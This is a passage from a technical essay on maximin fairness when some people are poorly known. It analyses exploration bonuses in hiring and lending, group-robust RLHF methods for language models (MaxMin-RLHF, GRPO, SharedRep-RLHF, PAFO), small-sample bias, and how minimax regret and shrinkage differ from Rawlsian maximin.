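to that probability. Here *x* describes an applicant's background, *x̄* is the average background, and *V* measures how much backgrounds vary in the training data. This has the same form as the penalty derived above, with *V*⁻¹ in place of Σ and the sign reversed. Applicants unlike those in the training data get the largest bonuses. Both algorithms updated their predictions after every 100 applicants, and both chose as many people to interview as the company's recruiters had.

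| Method | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. Their share of the applicants selected by the ordinary algorithm was about a third of their share of the pool, while the algorithm with the bonus raised it to nearly twice their share of the pool. Their bonuses were only slightly larger than other applicants' on average, but small differences can matter when about one applicant in 20 gets an interview. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

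The hiring rates are less certain than the demographic results, because nobody knows how applicants without interviews would have done. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not show. To check for this, they compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not detecting hidden weaknesses.

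The study has limits that this check does not address. The algorithms could learn only from people the company had actually interviewed, so they learned differently from how a live system would. Whether an applicant is hired also reflects the company's own judgment of quality. Neither algorithm penalized uncertainty, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a bonus to a best estimate, not how much harm a penalty would do. Li and colleagues note that gains from the bonus will not last if the newly selected applicants prove weaker.

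Exploration helped much less in a simulation of lending. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that approves a loan if the estimated probability of repayment plus half the width of its confidence interval exceeds a cutoff. In the experiment, exploration meant approving a random selection of applicants whose 95% intervals included the cutoff. Over ten simulated quarters, the results were very similar to those of simpler methods, including choosing at random from a broader group of uncertain applicants.

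The method that did reduce differences between groups, with little or no loss of profit, also assigned a value to the loans the bank refused. It is hard to tell why the method worked, because Lee and colleagues define that value so that refusing a likely defaulter counts as a gain, but the formula they give for training counts refusing a likely repayer as a gain. They also warn that random exploration can treat similar applicants differently, which may conflict with anti-discrimination law.

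Exploration is easiest to justify when a trial puts little burden on the person, as an interview usually does. Ana and Ben's original problem is harder. Standard and Reverse are equally uncertain for Ben, so a bonus raises both scores equally and the system still picks Standard. If Ben is unusual, he gets 1 instead of 9 until the system observes the result and switches to Reverse.

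## Do maximin training methods for language models protect the people they know least?

Developers usually train one language model for everybody, whereas employers and lenders decide about applicants one at a time. Since 2024, several teams have tried to protect minorities by applying maximin across people to groups, training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In experiments, this often helps groups with rare tastes, but it is less clear that it helps groups with little data, because most of these methods treat each group's estimated reward as if it were accurate.

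### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed the method that later researchers mostly use as their point of comparison. The developer chooses a number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. Training then goes as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Refit each cluster's reward model to the choices of its members. Repeat both steps until the clusters settle.
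3. Train the language model. At each update, estimate the average reward that every cluster gets from the model's current responses, find the lowest, and adjust the model to raise it, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Cluster A's reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.224. Cluster B's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.14. The annotator joins cluster A because its product is higher.

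Suppose that in the last step the language model earns an average reward of 3 from cluster A and 1 from cluster B. The next update uses only B's reward. If a few such updates raise B's average to 2.5 and lower A's to 2.2, training switches to A's reward.

### Why a single reward model fails minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra reward models with an impossibility result. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from people who pick the formal response 90% of the time, and 20% from people who pick it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's true figure and 64 points from the minority's.

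With two groups, a group's gap is (1 − its share of the feedback) × (the difference between the groups). A minority that gave 1% of the feedback would have a 79-point gap. More feedback in the same proportions would not close it.

The formal result concerns the parameters of the reward models. The distance between the single model's parameters and the right ones for group *u* is at least

ε(1 − η(*u*)) / (4*D*)

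where η(*u*) is the group's share of the feedback and *D* limits the size of the features that describe a response. The term ε measures how much further group *u* is from some comparison group than any other group is. Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a minimum for the reward that the group loses when a developer trains a language model on the single reward. It is also proportional to ε(1 − η(*u*)).

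This is a good argument against a single reward model, but a weaker one for maximin, because one language model still has to serve groups that disagree. The proof also assumes unlimited data, and therefore no estimation error, so it covers people whose tastes are rare but not people whose tastes are poorly estimated.

### What the experiments tested

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training on a single reward produced very positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

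For a larger test, they used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 play annotators with opposing preferences. They varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators in the data for the single reward model. The table shows the results for one pair of preferences. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Method | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
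|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single reward model falls below 50% accuracy for the minority once the ratio reaches 2:1, which supports the impossibility argument. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is harder to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning its two reward models from 60 annotators split evenly between the groups, so neither group was short of data. The closest baseline is therefore the single reward model with a 1:1 ratio. MaxMin-RLHF beat it for both groups on all three pairs of preferences, but by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

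Deciding which cluster has the lowest reward is also a problem. Choices reveal only differences between rewards, as with the concert and the film, but the algorithm compares the learned levels directly. The cluster it protects therefore depends partly on a number that the choices do not determine.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares how badly a language model predicts each group's choices, rather than comparing reward levels. It builds on DPO, which trains the model directly on people's choices. It measures prediction error by the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the response a person preferred. Training minimizes the loss of the worst-predicted group. The prompt includes the person's group, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

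Each group has a weight, and the algorithm multiplies that weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so the badly predicted group has more influence on the next update. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a small group does not lose influence merely because its examples appear less often.

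That correction makes a small group count fully but adds no information about it, so if the group gave only fifty answers, its interests are still estimated from those fifty.

A high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree. Even perfect predictions leave an average loss of 0.67 for a group that splits 60/40 on every question, compared with 0.20 for one that splits 95/5. The algorithm would keep favoring the more divided group even after it had learned all it could about that group.

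Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons. It gave a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and a simpler method that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. The advantage over the simpler method was small when the groups differed only in size and larger when one group was also harder to learn.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, the robust method improved accuracy for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries.

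If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, the worst-predicted countries were not the ones with the least data. On that reading, training raised the weights on Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 examples, and lowered them on India and China, which had 376 and 309. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor results to the original model, which was already bad at predicting the two groups whose weights rose. The experiment shows that the method helps badly predicted groups, which need not be the poorly known ones.

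### Sharing data between groups

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, directly studied groups that are both badly served and small. They repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its scores came close to the majority's.

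MaxMin-RLHF estimates each group's reward from that group's answers alone. If a minority gives 100 of 10,000 answers, the error in its estimated reward is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

SharedRep-RLHF tries to reduce this error by using what groups have in common, such as a liking for correct answers. A separate reward model needs a weight for every feature of a response. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a few shared traits, each of which is a full set of weights, and describes each group as a mixture of them:

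θ = *B* × *w*

Here θ is the group's set of weights, the columns of *B* are the traits, and the entries of *w*, which are at least 0 and sum to 1, give how much of each trait the group has. With 1,000 features, a separate model has to learn 1,000 numbers from the minority's answers. If everyone else's answers have already revealed two traits, a model that uses those traits has to learn only one, because the two entries of *w* sum to 1.

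But other people's answers may not reveal the traits. If there are two groups and at least two traits, one trait can be the majority's reward and another the minority's, so the groups share nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues used two groups throughout, with two traits in one experiment and 16 in the other, so the formula did not force the groups to share anything. Their gains may come from training one network on both groups' answers.

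Their theory does not support the error bound they give. The bound applies to every group and shrinks as the total number of answers grows, but it does not depend on how many answers the group itself has given. Taken literally, it guarantees an accurate reward for a group that has answered nothing. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that adds up each group's error on its own answers, then treats the sum as one group's error on everyone's answers. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

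In the film-review experiment, the majority wanted short text, and the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In the other experiment, the model solved grade-school math problems. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step questioning for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on math.

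| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share, with the largest gain at 1%. On math, it did better up to 10% and worse at 15% and 20%. This is roughly what one would expect if sharing helps a group with few answers but hurts a group that has enough of its own.

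The math results are too erratic to show whether these methods protect the people they know least. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, although it had less minority data to learn from, and SharedRep-RLHF's best score also came at 1%. Differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects.

SharedRep-RLHF also includes an uncertainty penalty, but it calculates a single penalty from everyone's answers and subtracts it from every group's reward. The same group has the lowest reward with or without the penalty, so the penalty cannot account for one group being less well known than another.

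### Raising the minority without lowering the majority

Maximin training may make other groups worse off. In PAFO, Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. PAFO trains a reward model rather than the language model itself, and it does not maximize the lowest group's reward. It works in three stages:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's choices.
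2. Train a copy further on the minority's choices alone, to get a minority specialist.
3. Train one final model to imitate the specialist on the minority's choices and the original on the majority's, while also fitting the choices themselves.

The final model takes a code for the user and a few of the user's past choices as input, so it needs no group label after training.

Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two sets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each user combines the scores of ten existing reward models in a different way, and the minority is the 15% of users whom the others agree with least. In DSP, each user likes one of five styles, such as business or literature, and three of the styles have 5% of the users each. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the users' choices correctly.

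| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized (stage 1) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, extra weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist (stage 2) | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO raised minority accuracy by about 5 points on both datasets compared with the personalized model it starts from, with no loss for the majority. This gain was 29% of the specialist's improvement on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Achieving the rest would have required a separate model for the minority.

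Giving the minority's examples extra weight worked nearly as well as PAFO on Personal-LLM. The minority there is 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so PAFO's advantage of 1.7 points comes to five pairs out of 300. On DSP, PAFO was ahead by about 2 points for both groups.

In Zhao and colleagues' main test, every simulated user had 20 training examples, so each user with unusual tastes was as well documented as any other. The test therefore does not cover someone like Ines, who has given only three answers. In a separate test, they gave the model zero, one, or two past choices from each user. Both choices raised overall accuracy, the first more than the second, but the overall figure does not show whether users with rare tastes gained as much as others.

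### How small samples hide unfairness

Sampling error can make a maximin rule protect the wrong group, and it can also hide that a group is doing badly. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, analyzes a planner who estimates each group's welfare from a finite sample, and finds that the planner is more likely to overfit to groups with little data, choosing an option that suits the sample better than it suits the group. A model that looks fair in training can therefore be systematically biased against those groups.

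Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, and each one truly satisfies 60% of majority users and 50% of minority users. The developer evaluates each version using 10,000 answers from majority users and 25 from minority users, then chooses the version with the highest measured satisfaction rate in its worse-served group.

With only 25 answers, about 11 of the 100 versions will score 64% or more for the minority by luck, if the versions' errors are independent. The rule will pick whichever of these has the highest majority score. The developer will see satisfaction rates of about 61% for the majority and typically about 67% for the minority. The model will appear to favor the minority slightly, although it actually serves them 10 points worse.

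A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how large such errors can be. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, there are *g* groups and *M* versions, and the answers are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate for a group with *n* answers is within

√( ln(2*gM*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of the truth. The lowest of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most, so the error in the worst-off group's welfare is no larger than the widest of these margins. The group with the fewest answers sets the limit.

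In the example, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.02 for the majority and 0.42 for the minority. Reducing the minority's margin to 0.05 would take about 1,800 minority answers, and more answers from the majority would not reduce it. This is one reason to spend more of an elicitation budget on small groups.

Training adjusts a model's weights continuously, so developers are not choosing from a list of 100 versions. For this case, Cousins replaces the number of versions with Rademacher averages, which measure how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Language models can fit a great deal of noise, so the danger is greater than in the example. Under the method of Ramesh and colleagues, a model could memorize a small group's examples. That group's training loss would then fall, and the algorithm would shift weight to other groups, even if the model still served the small group badly on new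 prompts.

A separate test set for each group exposes this kind of overfitting, as long as the developer does not also use it to choose the model. In the example, 25 new minority answers would give an estimate centered on the true 50%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

### People who differ from their group

These methods raise a group's average, so they can leave individuals unprotected even when the estimates for each group are perfect. Of the 1,000 Bens in the earlier example, 800 have usual tastes and 200 have unusual ones. If the system puts them all in one cluster, their average welfare is 7.4 under Standard, 3 under Hedge and 2.6 under Reverse. The Anas get at least 6 under every option. Maximin across clusters therefore picks Standard, as the best-estimate rule does, and the 200 Bens with unusual tastes still get 1.

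If the system gives the unusual Bens their own cluster, the numbers are the same as for pessimistic maximin, and the rule switches to Hedge. But these methods use expected reward, and a language model can randomize its responses, so training could instead settle on an even mix of Standard and Reverse if we ignore the pull toward the starting model. Whether maximin protects the unusual Bens depends on how finely the system divides people.

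Smaller clusters hide fewer people in their averages, but each cluster has less data. Splitting a cluster in half raises the standard error of each half's average by about 40%. If each person is a separate cluster, the system has to estimate Ines's interests from her three answers alone.

In their survey experiment, for example, Ramesh and colleagues trained the model to prefer a country's most popular answer to each question over another answer chosen at random. If 40% of a country's respondents pick one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, the model learns to prefer the first, even though 60% did not pick it. A better score for that country is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reflects the views of that 60%.

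### People in the wrong group

A person can also end up in a group whose tastes they do not share. Ramesh and colleagues take group membership as given. So do Mukherjee and colleagues, although they note that a developer could use the clustering from MaxMin-RLHF instead. A wrong label does more harm in Ramesh and colleagues' method, because the label is part of the prompt and affects the answers that person gets.

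Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by clustering annotators. They had placed every simulated annotator correctly by the fourth round, but this was an easy case because the annotators came from two equal groups with opposing preferences.

Clustering is much less reliable when people give few answers and the groups differ in size. Suppose 900 people belong to a majority that picks the formal response 70% of the time, and 100 belong to a minority that picks it 30% of the time. Even if both reward models are exactly right, a person who has given three answers has a 22% chance of being put in the wrong cluster. About 194 majority members would join 78 minority members in the minority's cluster, making up about 71% of it. With 15 answers each, the chance of a mistake falls to 5%, but majority members would still make up about a third of the minority's cluster.

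The errors are this large partly because the clustering rule ignores how common each group is. A rule that took group sizes into account would put fewer majority members in the minority's cluster. But with three answers per person and a 9:1 ratio of majority to minority, it would put only people who picked the informal response all three times in the minority's cluster. Only 34% of the true minority would meet that condition, so the system would treat the other 66% as majority members.

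Zhao and colleagues sort their Personal-LLM users by how often other users agree with them. They can calculate this because they simulated the users and know how each would score every response. A developer would have to estimate this agreement from real users' choices, and the estimates would be worst for the people who had made the fewest choices. Zhao and colleagues warn that inaccurate grouping may leave under-served users without enough protection. When they varied the cutoff for the minority between 10% and 20% of users, PAFO improved accuracy for both groups each time, but they did not test what happens when some users are put in the wrong group.

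## Does a maximin rule find the worst-off person or the least-known one?

Applying a rule that protects the worst-off person requires identifying that person. When a system has much more data about some people than others, the lowest score may belong to someone who is doing badly or to someone about whom it has little data. The word "maximin" adds to the confusion because it names both a principle about distribution and a principle about uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, the philosopher John Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things".

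### Two principles with one name

The maximin criterion of equity concerns distribution and corresponds to maximin across people, while the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty corresponds to maximin across hypotheses. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, describes the choice rule as extremely risk-averse and notes that Rawls did not think it suitable as a general guide. Rawls stated his reasons for the equity criterion so that none depended on the choice rule.

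People confuse the two partly because Rawls used both. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. As Stewart describes, he held that they should choose by maximin rather than by assigning probabilities. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that this leads to absurd decisions and that people in that position should maximize expected welfare. Someone could accept this objection to the rule for uncertain choice and still believe, for other reasons, that the worst-off should come first.

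Pessimistic maximin applies both principles at once. It depends only on the lowest plausible welfare of any person, not on why that number is low. It therefore treats a person whose welfare is known to be 3 the same as a person whose welfare is estimated at 6, with a margin of 3.

### Who should get two units of help?

Suppose a system knows that Ana's welfare is 4 and estimates that Ben's is 6, with a credible interval of 3 to 9. It can raise the welfare of one of them by 2.

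If Ana gets the help, her welfare rises to 6 but Ben's lowest plausible welfare stays at 3, so the guaranteed minimum is 3. If Ben gets it, his lowest plausible welfare rises to 5 and Ana's welfare stays at 4, so the guaranteed minimum is 4. Pessimistic maximin therefore helps Ben. The table shows the true minimum, which is the welfare of whoever is actually worse off after the help.

| Ben's actual welfare | True minimum if Ana gets the help | True minimum if Ben gets the help |
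|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

If Ben is at 6, as the system estimates, the true minimum stays at 4 instead of rising to 6. Helping him is the better choice only if his welfare is below 4. If 3 to 9 is a 95% interval from a normal distribution, there is about a 10% chance that it is.

Neither maximin principle sends the help to Ben by itself. The next table applies each of them separately and then both together.

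| What the rule measures | Average over Ben's possible welfare | Worst case in Ben's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Tie | Tie |
| Lowest welfare | Ana (5.4 compared with 4.0) | Ben (4 compared with 3) |

The help adds 2 to total welfare whoever gets it, so a rule that maximizes the total ranks the two choices equally, even if it considers only the worst case. A rule that counts only the worse-off person's welfare, but averages it over the possibilities, favors helping Ana. Only the combination of counting the worse-off person's welfare and considering the worst case favors helping Ben. Minimax regret, with regret measured in the lowest welfare, also favors helping Ana, because helping her leaves the lowest welfare at most 1 below what the better choice would give, while helping Ben can leave it 2 below.

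Suppose the system asks Ben a question, and his answer narrows the interval to 5–7. The guarantee is then 5 if Ana gets the help and 4 if Ben does, so pessimistic maximin switches to Ana. If Ben is at 6, asking the question raises the true minimum from 4 to 6, the same increase that another 2 units of help would have produced.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies the same trade-off for a decision maker who screens a population to find people in need. It defines a prediction-access ratio, the value of slightly more screening capacity divided by the value of slightly better prediction. When the ratio is below 1, slightly better prediction does more to reach the worst-off than slightly more screening. But Ben has a reason not to cooperate, because he would lose the help by answering the question. Under pessimistic maximin, someone who is doing reasonably well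 can gain by staying poorly known.

### Three ways to misjudge who is worst off

Like pessimistic maximin, picking the person with the lowest measured welfare can confuse ignorance with disadvantage. Suppose 100 people have the same welfare, and each person's welfare is measured with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The lowest measurement will average about 2.5 below the truth, so someone will appear badly off even though nobody is. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 2 for ten people and 0.5 for the other 90, the lowest measurement will belong to one of the ten about 95% of the time.

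League tables of hospitals have this problem. After a British newspaper named the hospital with the highest or lowest death rate in 2005/6, *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) reanalyzed data for 152 English NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Rates vary more by chance in small trusts than in large ones, and the data were consistent with this. Small trusts would therefore tend to appear at both ends of the table even if every trust were equally good.

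Ranking by lower bounds is designed to move poorly known people down, whereas errors in raw estimates can move them up or down. Ines's three scores for music average 70, with a lower bound of 47.4. A resident with 300 scores averaging 50 has a lower bound of 47.7, so Ines ranks below that resident even though her average is 20 points higher.

Shrinkage has the opposite effect, because it makes a newcomer who is doing very badly look fairly ordinary.

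To compare the three methods, suppose the care home has 90 residents with 300 scores each, like Tomas, and 10 newcomers with three scores each, like Ines. Everyone's true average comes from the same distribution, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The table shows who ranks last under each method.

| Ranking | Chance that the lowest-ranked resident is a newcomer | Average true welfare of that resident |
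|---|---|---|
| True averages | 10% | 25 |
| Raw averages | 43% | 30 |
| Lower ends of 95% intervals | 98% | 39 |
| Estimates after shrinkage | Under 1% | 25 |

The lower bounds nearly always pick a newcomer, who is typically about 14 points better off than the worst-off resident. Shrinkage does much better on average, picking someone almost as badly off as the worst-off resident. But it almost never picks a newcomer, even though the worst-off resident is a newcomer one time in ten. Under shrinkage, that newcomer gets no help unless the home collects more scores, however many times it repeats the decision.

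### When poorly known cases really are worse off

The table assumes that newcomers are, on average, as well off as everyone else. If they are worse off as a group, estimates of their welfare that are shrunk toward the overall average will be too high on average, as well as imprecise.

In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), George, Ročková and colleagues found this mistake on Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, reports death rates after heart attacks. About 15% of heart attack patients who reach a hospital alive die within 30 days. Some small hospitals treat only a few heart attack patients a year, so their rates are unstable, and the website's model shrinks them toward the national average. No single small hospital has enough patients to show that its estimate is wrong, but when the researchers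 considered small hospitals together, the risk of death was clearly well above average.

Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals* gives an average death rate of 28% in small hospitals and 12% in large ones. Part of that gap reflects differences between their patients. George and colleagues found that patients at the hospitals with the fewest heart attack cases averaged 84 years old, compared with 78 at the busiest, and more often had other serious conditions.

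To correct the model, George and colleagues shrank each hospital's estimate toward an average that depends on how many heart attack patients the hospital treats. They fitted the new model to two years of Medicare records and tested it on the following six months, where it predicted deaths much better than the old one. By its estimates, the same patient's odds of death are about 1.6 times as high at a hospital that treats 10 heart attack patients in three years as at one that treats 1,000. A patient with a 15% risk at the large hospital would have about a 22% risk at the small one. George and colleagues do not claim that low volume causes the extra deaths.

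The same change can alter who gets help in the care home. Suppose a newcomer's three scores average 30, and a well-known resident is at 38. Shrinkage toward the overall average of 50 gives the newcomer an estimate of 41.4, so the well-known resident appears worse off. If newcomers average 40 as a group and vary as much as other residents, shrinkage toward 40 gives an estimate of 35.7, and the newcomer appears worse off. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, using the newcomers' own average lowers their estimates only as far as the data on newcomers support.

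### Noisy groups in robust learning

Training methods that minimize the highest group loss can make a related mistake, because some loss comes from noise that no model could predict. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show that such a method can put too much weight on the noisiest group.

In their example, every value in the first group is 0.1, while values in the second are 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The model must predict the same number, 0.3 or 0.6, for both groups. Its loss is the average squared error, and its regret for a group is how much its loss there exceeds the lower of the two predictions' losses.

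| Prediction | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Regret, first group | Regret, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimizing the highest loss selects 0.6, because 0.26 is lower than 0.29. But 0.25 of the second group's loss comes from unpredictable variation and would remain even with a perfect estimate of the group's average. Choosing 0.6 raises the first group's loss by 0.21 to reduce the second group's by 0.03.

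This noise differs from uncertainty about a poorly known person. A method that focuses on high losses would treat the variation in Tomas's scores as a sign that the model serves him badly, just as Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust training favors groups whose members disagree.

### Comparing each group with its own best result

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the highest regret instead of the highest loss, which selects 0.3 in the example. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, give a short explanation of why this works. For a group with noise variance σ², the average squared loss of a model *f* is

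loss = σ² + average squared distance between *f* and the group's true average response.

If the available models include the right one for each group, the lowest achievable loss for that group is σ². Subtracting it leaves only the distance, so with unlimited data the choice of model no longer depends on how noisy each group is. Freni and colleagues apply the idea to random forests, which combine many decision trees. They also prove that a model's highest regret across the training groups equals its highest regret across all mixtures of them.

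Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, extended Agarwal and Zhang's method to data with known groups and applied it to records from hundreds of kidney transplant centers. They also derived guarantees for groups outside the data, provided the observed groups can approximate them. Agarwal and Zhang's method requires fitting a separate model to each group to find its lowest loss, which is slow when there are many groups. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, reach the same goal for squared loss with an algorithm that needs less computation.

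Another approach subtracts the loss of one common baseline, such as always predicting 0. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, this approach also selects 0.3, because the noise appears in both losses and cancels. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) favors it because minimizing regret can become computationally intractable once researchers add general constraints based on what they know about the target population. Mo and colleagues object that subtracting a baseline's loss pulls the result toward that baseline, so the approach works well only if the baseline is reasonable.

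Regret removes most of the bias toward noisy groups that have plenty of data, but some bias toward groups with little data remains. The method of Mo and colleagues estimates each group's lowest loss from that group's own answers. A model fitted to a few answers also fits some of their noise, so its loss is too low and the method subtracts too little. In a correctly specified linear regression with *p* coefficients and *n* answers, the noise that remains in a fixed model's measured regret averages σ²*p*/*n*. With σ² = 1 and 10 coefficients, that is 0.01 for a group with 1,000 answers and 0.5 for a group with 20. The group with 20 answers therefore appears to be served worse even if the model is equally accurate for both.

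### What regret leaves out

Regret also discards information that the equity criterion needs about who is badly off. If the system compares Ana and Ben each with their own best outcome, helping Ana leaves Ben 2 short and helping Ben leaves Ana 2 short, so the two choices tie even if Ana is certainly at 4 and Ben certainly at 6. The earlier calculation favored helping Ana because it measured regret in the lower of their two welfare levels.

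*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few summary numbers. One group's best single summary captures 90% of the variation in its data, and another's captures 60%. If both groups must share a summary, maximin across groups selects one that captures 36% for each. Minimax regret selects one that captures 54% for the first and 24% for the second, because each is then 36 percentage points below its best. Minimax regret thus gives less to the group with the lower best result. This is reasonable if that result is low because of noise, but not if it is low because the group has few good options and fairness requires giving it priority.

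Fries and colleagues also tested a regret-based method on measurements of the carbon dioxide, water and energy that ecosystems exchange with the atmosphere, repeating the test with 20 choices of regions. Compared with ordinary analysis of the pooled data, the method increased the share of variation captured in the worst-served region by a median of 25.6% for regions used in fitting and 16.6% for new regions, but the average across the fitted regions fell by a median of 7.5%. The method can therefore protect badly served groups in real data, though these groups were climate regions rather than people.

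Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that minimizing the highest regret sometimes leads to the worse choice. In one of their examples, a model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 for two groups, while another has losses of about 0.51 and 0.4. A third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the first group's regret is 0.5 under the first model and about 0.51 under the second. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, which lowers the first group's loss by about 0.01 but raises the second group's by 0.5. Minimizing the highest loss selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

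### How to separate ignorance from disadvantage

The simplest safeguard is to report each person's estimated welfare and its uncertainty separately, rather than combining them into one score. The table does this for Ben, with Ana's welfare still known to be 4. The last column treats each range as a 95% interval from a normal distribution.

| Ben's estimate and interval | Lower estimate | Lower worst case | Chance that Ben is worse off than Ana |
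|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (5 to 7) | Ana | Ana | Under 1% |
| 6 (3 to 9) | Ana | Ben | 10% |
| 3 (0 to 6) | Ben | Ben | 74% |
| 3 (2 to 4) | Ben | Ben | 98% |

Pessimistic maximin helps Ben in the last three rows. In the second row, he ranks below Ana only because the system knows little about him. Whether being poorly known is a burden that deserves help in itself is a separate question. If the system reports only the worst case, readers cannot tell whether Ben is getting help because he is badly off or because he is poorly known.

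Developers can also check whether more data would change the ranking by keeping each estimate fixed, narrowing its interval and seeing who comes last. Ines ranked below the resident who averaged 50, but a fourth score of 70 would raise the lower end of her interval from 47.4 to 50.4 and put her above that resident. Measuring people again is more informative, because the estimates may change too. If the person with the lowest of 100 equally noisy measurements is no worse off than the others, a fresh measurement of that person will average about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the first.

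For groups, developers can check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Suppose ten groups are each satisfied with 60% of a model's responses, and a developer has 50 answers from each. The standard error of each group's rate is 6.9 percentage points, so the measured rates will differ by about that much even though the groups are identical. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes a correction that subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance between groups. Here both are about 48, so the corrected variance is about zero. Without the correction, a developer may adjust the model to fix a gap that does not exist, which could make the model worse for everyone. The amount chance adds to the variance also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, so uncorrected gaps from different groupings are not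 comparable.

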